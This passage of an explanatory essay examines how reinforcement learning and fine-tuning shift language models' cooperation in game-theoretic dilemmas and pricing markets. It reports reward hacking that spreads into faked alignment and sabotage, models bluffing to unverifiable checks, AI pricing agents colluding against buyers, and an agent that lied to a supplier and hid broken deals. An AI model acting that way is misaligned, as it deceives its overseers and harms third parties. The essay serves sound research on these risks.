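2. A scorer gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group to get the answer's advantage.
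4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula for step 3 is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose three of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

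Two further terms restrain the update. One limits how far a single update can change the probability of any piece of text. The other penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. This penalty depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

None of these terms refers to another player, so any change in the model's cooperation is a side effect. Side effects are possible because the same network handles both mathematics and games. The model might carry over a habit of solving for the best payoff. Behaviour that the training never exercises might drift. Faulty checks might also reward cheating, which could change the model's character more broadly. Researchers have some evidence on each possibility, but little of it comes from social dilemmas.

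### A habit of solving for the best payoff

A payoff table looks much like a mathematics problem, so a model with plenty of practice at such problems may compute the value of each option and pick the largest. Before that practice, it would have followed a pattern from human writing. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found indirect support for this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each person's responses. Base models, which have had only pretraining, predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions did.

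The average loss of fit was 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning models, 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.07 for models adapted to process images. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human heuristics from text and that reasoning training overwrites them because it rewards correct answers, but they did not test this directly. The loss was nearly as large after instruction tuning, so training for correct answers can't be the whole cause. The loss from instruction tuning is also growing. In Alibaba's Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

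A model that behaves less like people could cooperate either more or less often than they do. GPT-3.5, for example, cooperated far more often than people do in single-round dilemmas. Post-training can also make a model better at predicting human behavior. Centaur, a model that researchers fine-tuned on human choices, predicted people's choices better than its base model did, even in experiments it had not trained on.

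Reasoning training can also make models rely more on a shortcut when judging what others believe. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on short stories in which somebody moves an object, sometimes while the main character is away. The models had to predict where that character would look for it. When the question used the word "thinks", models tended to answer as if the character were mistaken, which helped when that was true but hurt when the character had seen the move. Instruction tuning reduced this tendency somewhat, but further training for reasoning increased it. An agent that misjudges what its partner believes may also misjudge whether the partner will cooperate, even if it calculates well.

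### Drift in behaviour that nobody trains

Training a model on one task can damage its performance on others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A cooperative default might fade too if it is just another behaviour that the new training doesn't target. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a reason to expect less forgetting from reinforcement learning than from supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, language and coding. As the model improved at its new task, its scores on these benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

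Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to where it started because the model generates its own answers and the update makes some of them more frequent. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples come from outside and can move the model much further away. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, measured as the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition experiment, they built supervised examples that solved the task with the least possible divergence, and training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

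Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, likewise found that little changed inside a model. They followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but before training it could already solve 94.5% of the problems when given 256 attempts at each. They also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 checkpoints, so the training had mostly changed how often the model gave answers it could already produce.

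A similar shift could still matter for cooperation. If training halves the odds that a model cooperates, a model that cooperated 50% of the time drops to 33%, while one at 99% drops only to 98%. In a repeated game between copies of the model, each extra defection can provoke others. None of the benchmarks in *RL's Razor* measured social behaviour. The study therefore supports a general expectation that supervised fine-tuning will cause more unintended change than reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much cooperation either method removes.

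### When the training rewards cheating

A model can sometimes exploit gaps in automatic checks, for example by detecting a coding test and printing the expected output. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and Wright (2025) gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's development work. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims, help malicious actors and attempt sabotage, although nobody had trained it to do these things.

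The wider misconduct seems to depend on how the model interprets the cheating. Instructions that presented the tricks differently weakened the link between cheating and other misconduct without making cheating rarer. The effect also occurs outside Anthropic's tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up the study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They released their checkpoints, which other researchers could test in social dilemmas.

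An incomplete check can also teach a model to bluff. Imagine a model that has to judge whether a program contains a bug. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which no set of tests can fully confirm. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, gave models a reward *b* for every "correct" and a reward *r* for every confirmed bug. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *r* only with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding bugs. GRPO reinforces whichever answer scores above the group's average, so as a first approximation honesty should survive if

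*p* × *r* > *b*

One coding model found a valid bug in 73.5% of its attempts, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unproved "correct". In seven sets of experiments, honesty did not collapse in any run that met the condition at the start. Some runs just below the threshold also recovered, because the model got better at honest attempts before bluffing replaced them. Raising the honest reward further did not always help. When the expected reward for an honest attempt was three times the reward for bluffing, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

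Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division by the standard deviation, which shifts the threshold, and all their models were small. They also deliberately rewarded unproved claims. In a logic task that rewarded only proved answers, the models remained at least 90% honest throughout. Reinforcement learning with a sound and complete check therefore doesn't seem to teach bluffing by itself.

Training a model to behave well before reinforcement learning may delay bad behaviour without preventing it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, including to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking those rules. One experiment rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful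 answers to 82% of such requests and the rule-trained versions to 60%. After 120 steps, the difference had nearly disappeared. The rule-trained versions also learned to cheat on coding tasks.

After the coding experiment, the rule-trained models still cheated less than the original model on written tasks that didn't resemble the training. But reinforcement learning often weakened a preference for American companies, which the researchers had included among the rules and which was unrelated to the rewards. This case is closer to that of a cooperative default during mathematics training, which neither rewards defection nor protects cooperation. Khursheed and colleagues cite mixed results on whether good conduct survives ordinary capability training. In one study, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly, while in another, some effects of early alignment training disappeared.

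### The same games at three stages of training

The most direct evidence on cooperation comes from *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which follows the decline described in *The Memory Curse* through the stages of training. It tests seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, all far smaller than today's leading models. Each family includes the base model, a checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, and another after later training on preferences or rewards, for a total of 21 checkpoints.

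Copies of each checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds in seven games. Four were a public goods game, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma. The other three were a common-pool game, in which players decide how much of a shared resource to take; a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one player gives up points; and an assurance game, in which a project succeeds only if enough players join. The researchers used 84 combinations of payoffs and ran each five times, showing the players either the last two rounds or the last forty. In the prompts, they told the models there was a 99% chance of another round and asked them to maximize their long-run points.

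The table shows how the longer history changed cooperation, averaged over every game except the traveler's dilemma, where the researchers measured the size of claims instead.

| Stage of training | Change with 40 visible rounds instead of 2 | Families in which cooperation fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| After later training | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

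About 70% of the extra decline came from supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, as *RL's Razor* would predict. The remaining 2.8 points could be due to chance. Even the last row is weak evidence about checkable tasks. In four of the seven families, the later training was direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favour the better of two given answers and involves no reinforcement learning loop. Two of the other three used human preferences as the reward.

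When all the players are copies of one checkpoint, changing the checkpoint changes a player's partners as well as the player. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave different checkpoints the same saved records from public goods games. After supervised fine-tuning, models contributed 16 points less on average when they saw the record than when it was hidden, and after later training they contributed 22 points less. When the prompt announced the final round, the differences were still 16 and 12 points. A selfish player should keep its endowment in that round whatever has happened before, so the models were not simply calculating their best payoff. The effects varied widely between model families.

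Average cooperation with forty visible rounds also fell, mostly at the supervised stage. The traveler's dilemma figures show claims on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100 (the highest), where a high claim is the cooperative choice.

| Game | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common pool | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, three players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
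| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |
| Traveler's dilemma (claim) | 40 | 67 | 62 |

Post-trained models also responded more to payoffs than base models did. When the return to each player from one contributed point fell from 0.8 points to 0.4, contributions to the public good dropped by about 3 percentage points in base models, 10 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after later training. In a separate common-pool game test, telling models that the game would probably continue rather than end that round raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 after supervised fine-tuning and 25 after later training. Some of the lost cooperation may therefore have been indiscriminate.

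### Two families that trained on mathematics

Only two of the families show what happened when models were trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and their results conflict. In the public goods game with the highest return and forty visible rounds, DeepSeekMath contributed 98.6% of the time as a base model, 35.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.8% after reinforcement learning. The other family is Nemotron-Cascade, which NVIDIA built on a Qwen base model. Liu and colleagues tested it at seven stages and reported averages over five games. The table compares the two families on those five games, again with forty visible rounds, though the payoff settings differed slightly.

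| Stage of training | DeepSeekMath | Nemotron-Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 96% | 46.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45% | 45.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on human preferences | – | 38.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | – | 53.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 24% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on code | – | 53.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on software repair | – | 52.0% |

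DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade cooperated equally often after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics then roughly halved DeepSeekMath's cooperation. Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation barely changed during reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and software repair, though it fell by about 5 points in single-round games, which is still small compared with DeepSeekMath's drop.

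DeepSeekMath's result is also weaker evidence about program-checked rewards than it first appears. The mathematics questions had checkable answers, but DeepSeek scored the model's attempts with a reward model, which is another trained network, instead of a program. Nemotron-Cascade's mathematics stage rewarded correct answers and its code stage ran tests, but its software stage compared proposed repairs with reference solutions without running them. The large fall therefore occurred in the family trained with a learned scorer, while the family whose rewards came closer to automatic verification barely changed.

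Differences other than the scorer may explain why reinforcement learning affected the two model families differently. Nemotron-Cascade's supervised examples included general dialogue, and it also trained on human preferences and instructions before mathematics. DeepSeekMath, a specialist model, went straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two families also started from different base models.

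DeepSeekMath's choices don't look like skilful payoff maximization either. In the version of the volunteer's dilemma that requires the smallest sacrifice, a volunteer gives up an eighth of the benefit. Each of the three players volunteered 45.9% of the time before reinforcement learning and only 16.5% after it. After training, a player who never volunteered could therefore count on a volunteer among the other two in at most 33% of rounds, and would earn at most 33% of the benefit on average. Always volunteering would have earned 87.5% against the same partners. The training seems to have pushed the model towards the option that looks selfish, even where that option earned less.

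Cooperation fell only from 82% to 75% in the assurance game, but by more than half in each of the other four games. In the assurance game, joining the project is a player's best choice if enough others join. If training had made the model less cooperative regardless of payoffs, cooperation in this game would probably have fallen more, so the model may have learned something about payoffs but applied it poorly.

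### A cooperative habit, or a favourite option?

DeepSeekMath's base model cooperated 96% of the time, but a model can reach such a rate without any social habit, by choosing whichever option comes first in the prompt. Its later decline, which looks dramatic next to that figure, may therefore not show that a social habit was lost.

SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, is the clearest case. Its base version contributed to the public good at least 99.8% of the time at all four returns and cooperated at least 99% of the time in the other four symmetric games. In the traveler's dilemma, however, its claims averaged only about 4 on the scale of 100, close to the least cooperative choice. A general habit of cooperating should have produced high claims. A preference for the first option would explain both results if the prompts listed the cooperative action first and claims from lowest to highest,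 as those in *The Memory Curse* did.

The base versions of DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3, a family built on Meta's Llama, show milder signs of the same thing. Both cooperated almost constantly in most games but made claims of about 30, when random claims would average 50. In the common-pool game, both showed the least restraint at the middle two levels of temptation and more at the highest, which the payoffs don't explain.

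The results change when these three families are separated from the rest. The percentages below are calculated from the published averages for the same five games, with forty visible rounds.

| Families | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, SmolLM2, Tülu 3 | 96% | 42% | 31% |
| InternLM2, Nemotron-Cascade, OLMo 3, Zephyr | 46% | 41% | 42% |

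Nearly all of the average fall in cooperation comes from the three families whose base models almost always cooperated. In the other four, cooperation fell by only about 5 points. Post-training may have replaced a fixed response in the first three families with choices that depend on the game. In the traveler's dilemma, where their fixed response had been to make low, uncooperative claims, supervised fine-tuning raised claims in all three.

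The increase in sensitivity to long histories depends less on these three families. A model that always picks the same option can't react to its history, so the three families partly explain why cooperation fell so little in base models. Without them, the longer history still lowered cooperation by about 3 points in base models, 7 after supervised fine-tuning and 9 after later training. That increase is smaller than in the full set and rests on only four families, one of which, InternLM2, became less sensitive to history after post-training.

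A fixed response can't explain the change in DeepSeekMath's last training step, though. After supervised fine-tuning, its cooperation ranged from 9% in the prisoner's dilemma to 82% in the assurance game, so it was already distinguishing between games. Its average cooperation then fell to 24%, which was a real change in behaviour.

### Training that raises cooperation

Reinforcement learning can also undo a decline in cooperation. Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation rose by 14.5 points when it was trained to follow explicit instructions. The reward at that stage depended on whether answers met requirements such as a set format, not on partners, so this increase was also a side effect.

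The increase in cooperation may not have been a better default. Before that stage, the model's cooperation fell by about 13 points from the most favourable payoffs to the least favourable. Afterwards it fell by less than 1 point, so the model cooperated more, but its cooperation depended less on whether cooperating was worthwhile. By the end of code training, the drop was back to about 13 points, with hardly any loss of cooperation. These estimates vary considerably between runs, but they suggest that training on checkable tasks can make a model more sensitive to payoffs without making it much less cooperative overall.

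Developers can also reward cooperation directly. Suppose the reward in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is the two players' combined score. Cooperating then earns a higher reward than defecting, whether the partner cooperates (6 versus 5) or defects (5 versus 2). GRPO would reinforce cooperation as readily as it reinforces a correct sum.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used moral rewards of this general kind in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some rewards were utilitarian, based on everyone's outcomes, and others were based on moral rules about how to act. They got a model to unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) points out that the training and test games were very similar, so the result is weak evidence of a general change.

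*Pedagogical Games* describes a harder test, in which a model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated settings. The reduction occurred only after training on repeated public goods games, not two-player reciprocity games, and only when the games' difficulty suited the model's ability.

Supervised fine-tuning can also shift cooperation in a chosen direction. Lu and colleagues trained their selfish and moral versions of GPT-4o without rewards. They calculated the best choice under each goal and gave the model those choices as examples. The direction of the change therefore depends on the examples or rewards at least as much as on the training method.

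### The experiment still missing

A controlled test would train several copies of one checkpoint in different ways. One copy would train with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. A second would imitate correct solutions to the same problems until it matched the first copy's accuracy. A third would receive random rewards at the same frequency to isolate the effect of the updates themselves, similar to a control that Bottman and Oblomkov used. A fourth would train on coding tasks whose tests a model can cheat.

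The researchers would then give every copy the same games. They would shuffle the order of the options, vary the payoffs and include partners with fixed rules, such as tit-for-tat and constant defection. Some games should make cooperation the most profitable choice, and others should make helping free. The possible causes predict different results:

| Cause | Copies that should change most | Where cooperation should fall |
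|---|---|---|
| A habit of solving for the best payoff | Those that trained on correctly checked mathematics | Only where defecting pays |
| Drift | Those whose outputs moved furthest, whatever the reward | No consistent pattern |
| Rewarded cheating | Those that trained on faulty tests | Even where helping is free |

The procedure would need several starting models and repeated training runs. In the public goods game, differences between model families accounted for 91% of the variation in how supervised fine-tuning changed contributions, so a result from one family may not hold in another. Liu and colleagues played every game five times but had only one trained copy of each checkpoint, so nobody knows whether a second DeepSeekMath with the same training would also have stopped contributing.

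## When is a cooperative default a mistake?

A person who trusts strangers too readily usually loses out a few times and becomes more careful. A language model doesn't learn from its losses unless its developers retrain it or an operator gives it a memory. Every copy also starts with the same default, and one that works well for helping two colleagues share a calendar can fail when the model is bargaining with a stranger over a used car. Anyone who finds a way to exploit one copy can use it on all the others, which gives people more reason to look for weaknesses.

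*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested open models in a setting where cooperation couldn't earn a returned favour or a good reputation. The prompt told the model that its partner changed between rounds, and the partners had no memory. People in comparable experiments cooperated 28.5% of the time on average, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time. Those models were still following a rule that suits repeated dealings with the same partner.

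### A good rule in the wrong game

Models can misapply reciprocity as well as generosity. Celso de Melo and colleagues showed this in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* with a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, described to the models as an investment game. If both players chose the green project, the cooperative option, they earned 5 points each, and if both chose the blue one, they earned 3 each. If they chose differently, the player who chose blue earned 7 and the player who chose green earned 2. The models played against a script, though the prompt described their partner as a person from an online pool.

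The researchers varied this partner's reputation, strategy and facial expressions. Its reputation was positive, negative or unknown, and its strategy was either extortionate or generous, based on Press and Dyson's work. After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face. A "cooperative" face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the model, a "competitive" face did the opposite, and a neutral face never changed. Three ordinary models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) played 702 games each, and three reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) played 180 each.

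| Partner | Cooperation, ordinary models | Cooperation, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Generous strategy | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| Extortionate strategy | 20–26% (corrected) | 17.7% |
| Positive reputation | 58.5% | 61.9% |
| Negative reputation | 33.4% | 41.5% |

The paper reports that ordinary models cooperated with extortionate partners 33.4% of the time. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the figure for partners with a negative reputation is identical, down to its standard error. Each strategy appeared equally often with each reputation and each face, so the average cooperation rate must be the same whether it is taken across strategies, reputations or faces. The figures for reputations and faces put that average between 47.3% and 50.1%. Since the models cooperated 74.4% of the time with generous partners, the rate with extortionate ones must be between 20% and 26%. The averages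 for ordinary models also come from an analysis that included human players, so the comparison between the two columns is only approximate.

Ordinary models cooperated 54.6% of the time with partners who showed the cooperative face and 43.6% with those who showed the competitive one. A partner can fake a friendly expression without giving anything up, so this sensitivity gives partners another way to exploit the models. The faces had no significant overall effect on the reasoning models' choices.

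In the same study's harmony game, where cooperating always pays more, the model earned these points:

| | Partner chooses green | Partner chooses blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Model chooses green** | 8 | 7 |
| **Model chooses blue** | 7 | 3 |

Green earns 1 point more than blue if the partner chooses green, and 4 points more if the partner chooses blue. Green always earns more, so there is no dilemma, and the partner's reputation, strategy and face are irrelevant. Yet the ordinary models chose green only about 60% of the time. They usually chose it with generous partners, but they often answered blue with blue. After a round in which both players chose blue, GPT-4o explained that choosing blue again was "likely safer". Claude 3.5 wrote that blue would guarantee it at least 7 points, but blue earns only 3 if the partner also chooses blue.

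Matching the partner's last move is a good rule in the prisoner's dilemma because it deters exploitation. In the harmony game, matching a partner who chooses blue earns 3 points, while choosing green would earn 7. The reasoning models never made this mistake, and GPT-5.2 correctly explained that green earned more whichever color the partner chose. Working out the payoffs apparently corrected the misuse of the matching rule.

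Thinking before each move is less clearly responsible. When the researchers set the reasoning effort to its minimum, the same three models still cooperated throughout 53 of 54 games. In the other game, Claude 4.6 switched to blue in round five to pressure a partner who had chosen blue four times, and lost 4 points as a result. The newer models' training may therefore matter more than how long they think. A reasoning mode also does not guarantee success, since none of six open models cooperated fully in the harmony game, and at least two of them were thinking models.

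### What does unconditional cooperation cost?

An agent that always cooperates with a constant defector earns nothing when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table compares this rule with three others over 100 rounds.

| Agent's rule | Agent's points | Defector's points |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 100 | 100 |
| Tit-for-tat | 99 | 104 |
| Tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in three | 66 | 236 |
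| Always cooperate | 0 | 500 |

Against a partner that always defects, an unconditional cooperator scores 100 points less than an agent that also always defects, while tit-for-tat scores only 1 point less. The partner earns 500 points from the unconditional cooperator but only 104 from tit-for-tat, so it has a strong incentive to seek out unconditional cooperators. Forgiveness also loses points here, because the partner defects again each time it is forgiven.

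*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested how much language models forgive. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round games against partners who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The researchers first checked that the models could answer questions about the rules and the record, and mostly found 80% to 100% accuracy. They told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run. A random partner doesn't respond to what the model does, so always defecting earns the most points.

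Llama 3 came closest to that. It cooperated less than 30% of the time with every partner who defected at all, but almost always with one who never did. Llama 2 mostly defected against hostile partners but cooperated steadily when the partner defected in less than about 30% of rounds. GPT-3.5 still cooperated 20% to 40% of the time with partners who defected in most rounds. With a partner who cooperates 70% of the time at random, cooperating earns an average of 1.7 points less per round than defecting at the payoffs above. However, the models could not know at first that the partner was random, and tolerating a few defections makes sense if they might be accidents.

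Tit-for-tat succeeded because it was nice, forgiving and retaliatory, and no model was all three in any condition. Fontana and colleagues also found a failure that runs against the usual effect of long histories. When Llama 2 could see the full record, it learned to defect against a constant defector within about ten rounds, but then gradually returned to cooperating and was doing so fully by the second half of the game. It kept defecting when it saw only the last ten rounds.

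These three models are old, and today's leading models are much harder to exploit. De Melo and colleagues found that tit-for-tat best described how all three reasoning models played against an extortionate partner with a positive or unknown reputation. Open models are less reliable. Llama 4 hardly distinguished between generous and extortionate partners, and in some conditions cooperated more with the extortionate ones. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 made the opposite mistake and refused to cooperate with generous partners who had a bad reputation, so a suspicious default can fail too.

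### When cooperation harms somebody else

Two competing sellers face a prisoner's dilemma in which the cooperative choice is to keep prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied pricing programs in a simulated market of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, and later researchers reused the market to study language models. In the version below, each unit costs 1 to make. Competition in a single round leads to a price of 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. Each seller's profits follow from the market's demand formula.

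| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.92** | 34 | 12 |
| **Seller charges 1.47** | 37 | 22 |

If both sellers move from the low price to the high one, together they gain about 23, while buyers lose about 39 by the usual measure of consumer benefit for this kind of demand. The sellers' cooperation succeeds by any measure that counts only the players, but it leaves sellers and buyers worse off overall.

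Calvano and colleagues studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a score for each price in each situation and updated it from the profit it earned. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not communicate. When one cut its price, its rival retaliated for a limited time and then gradually returned to the old price. The same retaliation and forgiveness make a cooperative rule robust in Axelrod's tournaments, and here they protected the high price. Collusion weakened as sellers were added but remained substantial with three or four. The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude.

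Language models can keep prices high without such practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximize its user's long-run profit and did not mention collusion or say that the rival was an AI. Prices settled above the competitive level under both prompts they used. With one prompt, profits came close to those of a monopoly. The other prompt, which pointed out that undercutting the rival usually increases sales, led to lower prices.

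The agents wrote plans for themselves, and some of these warned against starting a price war. To find out whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan and let it set its next price again. Inserting one of the warnings raised the price by 0.039 on average, while inserting a plan to undercut the rival lowered it by 0.038. Both effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but they show that the written plans influenced the agents' behaviour.

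Better reasoning did not solve the problem. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, and its prices averaged 1.79. This doesn't prove that a cooperative default is at work, because high prices serve long-run profit and a purely selfish agent could choose them too. But it does mean that an agent can cause harm because it is good at sustaining cooperation.

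Theory predicts that sellers who care less about the future should compete harder. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, but the agents barely changed their prices. By contrast, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that agents charged less when their prompts put a lower number on the value of future profit. A model may find it easier to act on a number than on a general preference. In the same study, two patient agents raised prices by 22%, four by 11% and five by 3%. Mixing language models with Q-learning programs kept prices near the competitive level.

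How a seller sets up its agent also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and competition should push prices down to cost. Most conventional learning algorithms ended up pricing near cost. Language models that saw their rival's past prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high when they played copies of themselves. Models that saw only summaries of their own results, and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards competitive prices. The paper also reports mixed markets in which one agent held a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it to win the customers, which left both prices above cost.

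Sellers can also cooperate by dividing a market between them, without agreeing on a price. Agents that sold several goods did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

Agents that can talk to each other make explicit deals. The testing company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which models operate competing vending machines and can email each other. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This lowered its margin from 65 cents to 64, so Sol would earn more than by keeping the deal if it sold 2% more bottles. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 dropped its deal with Kimi but didn't say so for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi. Vending Times' *AI models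 collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

Kimi lost sales by trusting other sellers, which supports the bug view, but customers benefited when the deals were broken. Competition law is meant to encourage sellers to defect from cartels. An agent that kept its word in every deal would have been a better partner for other sellers but worse for buyers. It would have been best to refuse the deal at the start, and models differ in whether and why they refuse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 turned down a deal because it was "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appealed to ethics. An agent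 that refuses for fear of punishment may stop refusing once it decides that nobody is checking.

### When may an agent be generous with its user's money?

An agent that spends a customer's money on cooperation needs a justification that the customer could accept.

Some generosity is an investment. In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that plays tit-for-tat instead of always defecting risks 1 point of the user's money to gain 196 from a partner who reciprocates. A user who wants the best long-run result has in effect already approved this risk, and an agent that refused to take it would serve the user badly.

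When an agent cooperates in a single deal with no consequences for reputation, it is making a gift on the user's behalf. The user may want to make that gift, as a charity or a family business might, but the agent shouldn't assume so. A prompt that doesn't address the question is weak evidence of consent, especially when the sums are large, and asking usually takes little effort. Operators can also specify in advance whether the agent should cooperate. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) found that instructions could override a model's cooperative default, with the largest effect in a trust game and very little in chess. The default therefore matters most where the instructions don't cover the situation.

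Loyalty to the user has limits as well. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that defection can be the best choice even in a repeated game, if the agent knows how many rounds there are and that its partner will always cooperate. Over 100 rounds with such a partner, an agent earns 500 points by defecting and 300 by cooperating. A user could reasonably demand the extra 200 in a board game, but in business it matters how the agent gets its results. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. People expect a human purchasing manager to bargain hard without lying, and users have no right to more when they give the job to a model.

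A user also can't consent on behalf of the buyers a cartel overcharges, and may not know the cartel exists. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not, although agents built on GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiments. They quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who told companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

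### Four conditions for failure

A cooperative default fails when there are no future rounds, when partners don't reciprocate, when cooperating harms third parties, or when the agent misreads the payoffs. Retaliation and calculation, the two obvious fixes, each solve only some of these problems.

| Condition | Does answering defection with defection help? | Does working out the payoffs help? |
|---|---|---|
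| No future rounds | No, because there is no later round to do it in | Yes, if the agent knows that the game is ending |
| Partners who don't reciprocate | Yes, it prevents nearly all of the loss | Yes, if the agent keeps track of what they do |
| Victims outside the game | No, it holds a cartel together | Only if the agent counts the victims' losses |
| Misread payoffs | No, in the harmony game it causes the loss | Yes |

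An agent that works out when its partner will return, retaliates promptly and reads payoffs correctly avoids three of these failures. In a market with one rival, the same abilities make it better at keeping prices high. Whether it keeps them high depends on its goal. If the agent in the pricing example counted the buyers' 39 as well as the sellers' 23, it would charge the lower price.

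## Can agents reason their way to cooperation?

An agent that works out its payoffs and then defects may be playing the game correctly. Its designers can try to make it more generous, but they can also change the game so that even a selfish agent gains more by cooperating than by defecting. An agent that calculates well will then cooperate without a default, and better reasoning should make it cooperate more reliably.

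Game theorists call such changes mechanisms. *CoopEval*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared four of them: repeating the game, giving players reputations, letting a mediator play for them, and letting them sign contracts.

### Four ways to change the game

In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the partner gets 0. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2.

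In the repeated game, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. At these payoffs, permanent retaliation deters a selfish partner from defecting if that chance is at least 50%.

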